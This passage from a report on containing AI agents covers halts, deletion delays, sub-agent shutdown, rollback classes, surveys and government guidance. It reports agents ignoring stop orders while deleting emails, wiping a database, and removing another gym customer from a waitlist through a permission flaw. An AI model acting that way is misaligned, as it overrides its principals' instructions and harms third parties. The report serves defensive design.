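The halt also has to work without the agent's cooperation. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected the OpenClaw agent to an email inbox and told it to ask before acting. It began deleting emails anyway and kept going despite repeated orders to stop. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost the instruction to ask first when its software condensed earlier text to save space. In an account quoted by PC Gamer, Yue described being unable to stop the agent from a phone and having to run to the computer it was on.

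An instruction in the context window can disappear, and an agent may not obey a new one. A halt built into the harness or the gateway doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. The person on duty also needs a way to trigger it remotely.

False alarms are the main drawback. If a large supplier with several subsidiaries changes banks, three legitimate payments could stop the whole payment run. An outsider might also cause halts deliberately by sending suspicious invoices. Pausing only the payments to changed accounts would reduce both problems, but an agent under a thief's control could still misuse its other permissions.

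### Delays before permanent actions

A delay that lets people cancel an action has to cover every route to that action, especially the ones agents use. Railway's website already delayed the deletion of storage volumes by 48 hours so customers could change their minds. But the PocketOS agent sent its request through the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that it had extended the 48-hour delay to that interface.

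Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the agent's request had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. A company that relies on a supplier's backups should ask whether an agent's token could delete them along with the original data.

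Storing deleted data for two more days usually costs little, but delaying a payment can make it late, and a support agent is much less useful if its replies are held for an hour in case someone cancels them. A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the two days end on Sunday, before most staff return. Each scheduled deletion should send an alert to someone who is working.

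### Shutdown that reaches sub-agents

Stopping an agent can leave many sub-agents running. Suppose an agent starts five sub-agents, each of those starts five more, and each of the new ones also starts five. Stopping only the first agent leaves 155 sub-agents running.

To stop a failing agent and all its sub-agents, the harness needs a record of which agent started which. It should first block new instances and new tool calls, because an agent that is still running could replace the sub-agents that have been stopped. Next it should cancel the agents' tokens and end every instance in the record. It also has to clear queued jobs and scheduled actions, such as transfers. Finally, an administrator should check that nothing in the record is still active.

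The Australian agency and its partners warn that operators can't always see the sub-agents an agent starts. They recommend forbidding agents to delegate work without approval, unless each delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

A sudden shutdown leaves work half finished. The payments agent might have scheduled a transfer but not yet marked the invoice as paid, so a restarted agent could pay it again. Before restarting the agents, a clerk would have to compare the bank's list of transfers with the invoice records. The shutdown order also can't stop another company's agents, even if they are still acting on a message the stopped agent sent.

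### What rollback can restore

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly reverse the agent's changes to the outside world.

The supplier file and the agent's context have to match. If the manufacturer restores the file but not the context, the agent may still treat the fraudulent account as correct and enter it again. If it restores only the context, the agent may lose its record of paying an invoice and pay it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both together and keeps a separate memory of the failed attempt, so that the agent can try something else.

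Changes to other systems are harder to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded it in full, whoever is undoing the action must be able to put it back without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. They divide agents' actions into five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example from an accounts department |
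|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing | Reading a purchase order |
| Restorable | The earlier state can be put back exactly | Editing a private draft after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Cancelling an order for a fixed fee |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Asking a bank to return a completed transfer |
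| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the result | Emailing a confidential contract to a competitor |

Backups help a company recover lost data, but they can't reverse a disclosure. If an email containing a customer's medical record has been sent, deleting the sender's copy doesn't retract it. The company can apologise and ask the recipient to delete the email, but it can't make them forget what it said.

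Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can reach through MCP. Of the 203 that change something, they classed 115 as irreversible. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from AI, only 75 matched the review, and most of the others received a more severe rating. Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the circumstances. In their tests, reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved plain-text draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

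Rolling back an agent's edit can also erase later work that should be kept. In eight tests, the researchers let an agent edit a file, made a later change themselves, and then restored the original. The later change was lost every time. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs. When both changes affected the same line, it left the file as it was for a person to resolve.

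If the manufacturer restored last week's supplier file to remove one fraudulent account number, it would lose every legitimate update since then. A safer program would change back only that number, and only if the file still contained the number the agent had entered. Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of conditional reversal on a small database, and it preserved later changes. Correcting the file would not recover money already sent.

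When software can't restore the exact earlier state, it can try compensating actions, such as refunding a customer whom an agent charged by mistake. Some systems keep a list of an agent's actions and undo them in reverse order. If an agent created a supplier record and then an order that depended on it, the software has to remove the order first. *POLAR* (2026) proposes working out the recovery steps before an agent acts, so that a person can inspect them before approving the action. This could help the person notice that an action has no recovery steps, though the tested version did not simulate everything the action would change.

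Requiring approval for every action that can't be undone would create a lot of work. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of earlier agent runs. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rules would have required 1,904 approvals, covering about 22% of the agents' tool calls. Requiring approval before every change would have taken almost the same number, 1,895. The more detailed rules covered all 29 attack actions that the researchers could identify, compared with 18 for the simpler rule, entirely because they treated web requests as a possible way for data to leave. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so newer agents might need a different number of approvals.

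### The gym booking

Even without an attacker, an agent can take an action it can't reverse. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked an OpenClaw agent to book gym classes. The agent found a way around the booking system's limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether the agent could move him up a waiting list.

The agent found that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed another customer from the list. According to Information Age, the agent told Andrew that he had moved from fourth place to third. When Andrew asked it to put the other customer back, it said it couldn't.

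The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about the case the day after the report. The agency described the danger as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its literal objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. It advised people to review and approve agents' actions, especially those that might affect other users or outside services.

The flaw let the agent remove a customer but not add one. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the action was probably hard to recover rather than irreversible, since the gym's staff could presumably have given the customer the place back. If the class had been held before they did, the customer would have missed it permanently.

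The gym's booking system failed to enforce account permissions, so limiting the permissions on Andrew's account would not have helped. The company that made the software needed to check that customers could cancel only their own reservations. Andrew could have set the harness to require his approval before any cancellation.

The evidence comes largely from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age reports that many readers doubted the story. The agency's notice relies on the ABC report and doesn't mention an investigation of its own. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The failure is plausible, and the PocketOS deletion is a better-documented example of an agent choosing a destructive shortcut.

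### Confidence and practice

In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 91% of respondents believed they could rapidly contain a compromised agent, but the share that applied behavioural monitoring or credential revocation ranged from 36% to 45%, depending on the control and the type of agent. This implies that, for each control and type of agent, at least about 46% of respondents were confident without reporting that control. Only 41% included cancelling tokens, keys or certificates in their procedures for identity incidents.

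Other surveys found much less confidence. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 600 people in Europe. Compare the Cloud's *AI Governance and Enterprise Risk* reports that 59% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and only 21% said it could do so within half an hour. Even in half an hour, the payments agent in the earlier example could send $100,000.

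The two surveys may have got different results because they asked different questions. "Rapidly" can mean minutes or a day, and it is easier to agree that a company can contain an agent than to say how long it would take. ISACA's question is more useful because it asks for a time. A company can find that time by stopping a test agent and its sub-agents and measuring how long the last access token keeps working.

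Companies seem to have invested more in watching agents than in stopping them. TechInformed reports on a survey by Kiteworks, a data security vendor, in which 56% to 59% of organisations had controls such as monitoring and human review, while 37% to 40% had controls such as kill switches and network isolation. About 60% could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent.

Headlines sometimes exaggerate how unprepared companies are. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes a survey in which 230 American bankers named the AI risk area where their bank was least prepared. Of these, 34% named kill switches and 38% named reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline adds these figures together, but a bank can be least prepared in one area and still have some protection there.

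Sinch, which sells communications software, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers and found that 74% of their companies had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent (*Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*). The figure was 81% among companies with the most mature governance, perhaps because they notice more problems or act on them sooner. "Rolled back" here means that the company withdrew the agent, not that it reversed the agent's actions. The most common reason was exposure of customer data, which withdrawing the agent could not undo.

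### How far to deploy agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) take a cautious position in their May 2026 guidance. They group the risks of agents into five categories:

| Category | What can go wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone misuses its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent to approve payments |
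| Design and configuration | The company sets up permissions or boundaries badly | A support agent relies on permissions that it checked only at start-up |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Connections between agents and tools spread a fault | Agents keep replanning until the system is overloaded, then accept each other's false outputs |
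| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Separate logs hide which agent caused a wrong payment |

The agencies recommend controls for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until security methods and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also suggest considering alternatives to agents, such as abolishing a repetitive process that has little value.

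Many companies have already gone further than this. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 99% of organisations used agents, some of which could reach data that might include financial records and customers' personal information. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports on another survey, by Enterprise Management Associates for the security company Cequence, which found that 65% of enterprises had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. Nearly 46% were still expanding their use of agents across departments. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* adds that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no unnecessary access, but only 32.7% set them up with least privilege. Both sponsors sell security products, but even if the true figures are much lower, many companies are not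 following the agencies' advice.

There is a reasonable case for wider use. In July, the Australian agency itself encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their security, starting with lower-risk uses and giving agents more autonomy as confidence grows. The May guidance also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which would hardly be necessary if agents did only low-risk work. The risk of a task also depends partly on its controls. A payments agent that can lose at most $10,000 before it stops is much less risky than one that can lose $2.4 million.

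This argument works only if the controls exist and someone has tested them, and the surveys suggest that often neither is true. It is also much stronger for payments than for confidential data, because a company can cap a payment, delay it and sometimes recover it, but can't recall a disclosed record. The agencies' strict advice therefore makes most sense for agents that handle sensitive data, especially if they also read messages from strangers and can send messages out.

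A sensible compromise for the manufacturer would be to let the payments agent pay matched invoices under a low cap and a daily limit, and to delay payments to any supplier whose account has changed. The mailbox agent should have no access to contracts or staff records, however much time it might save.
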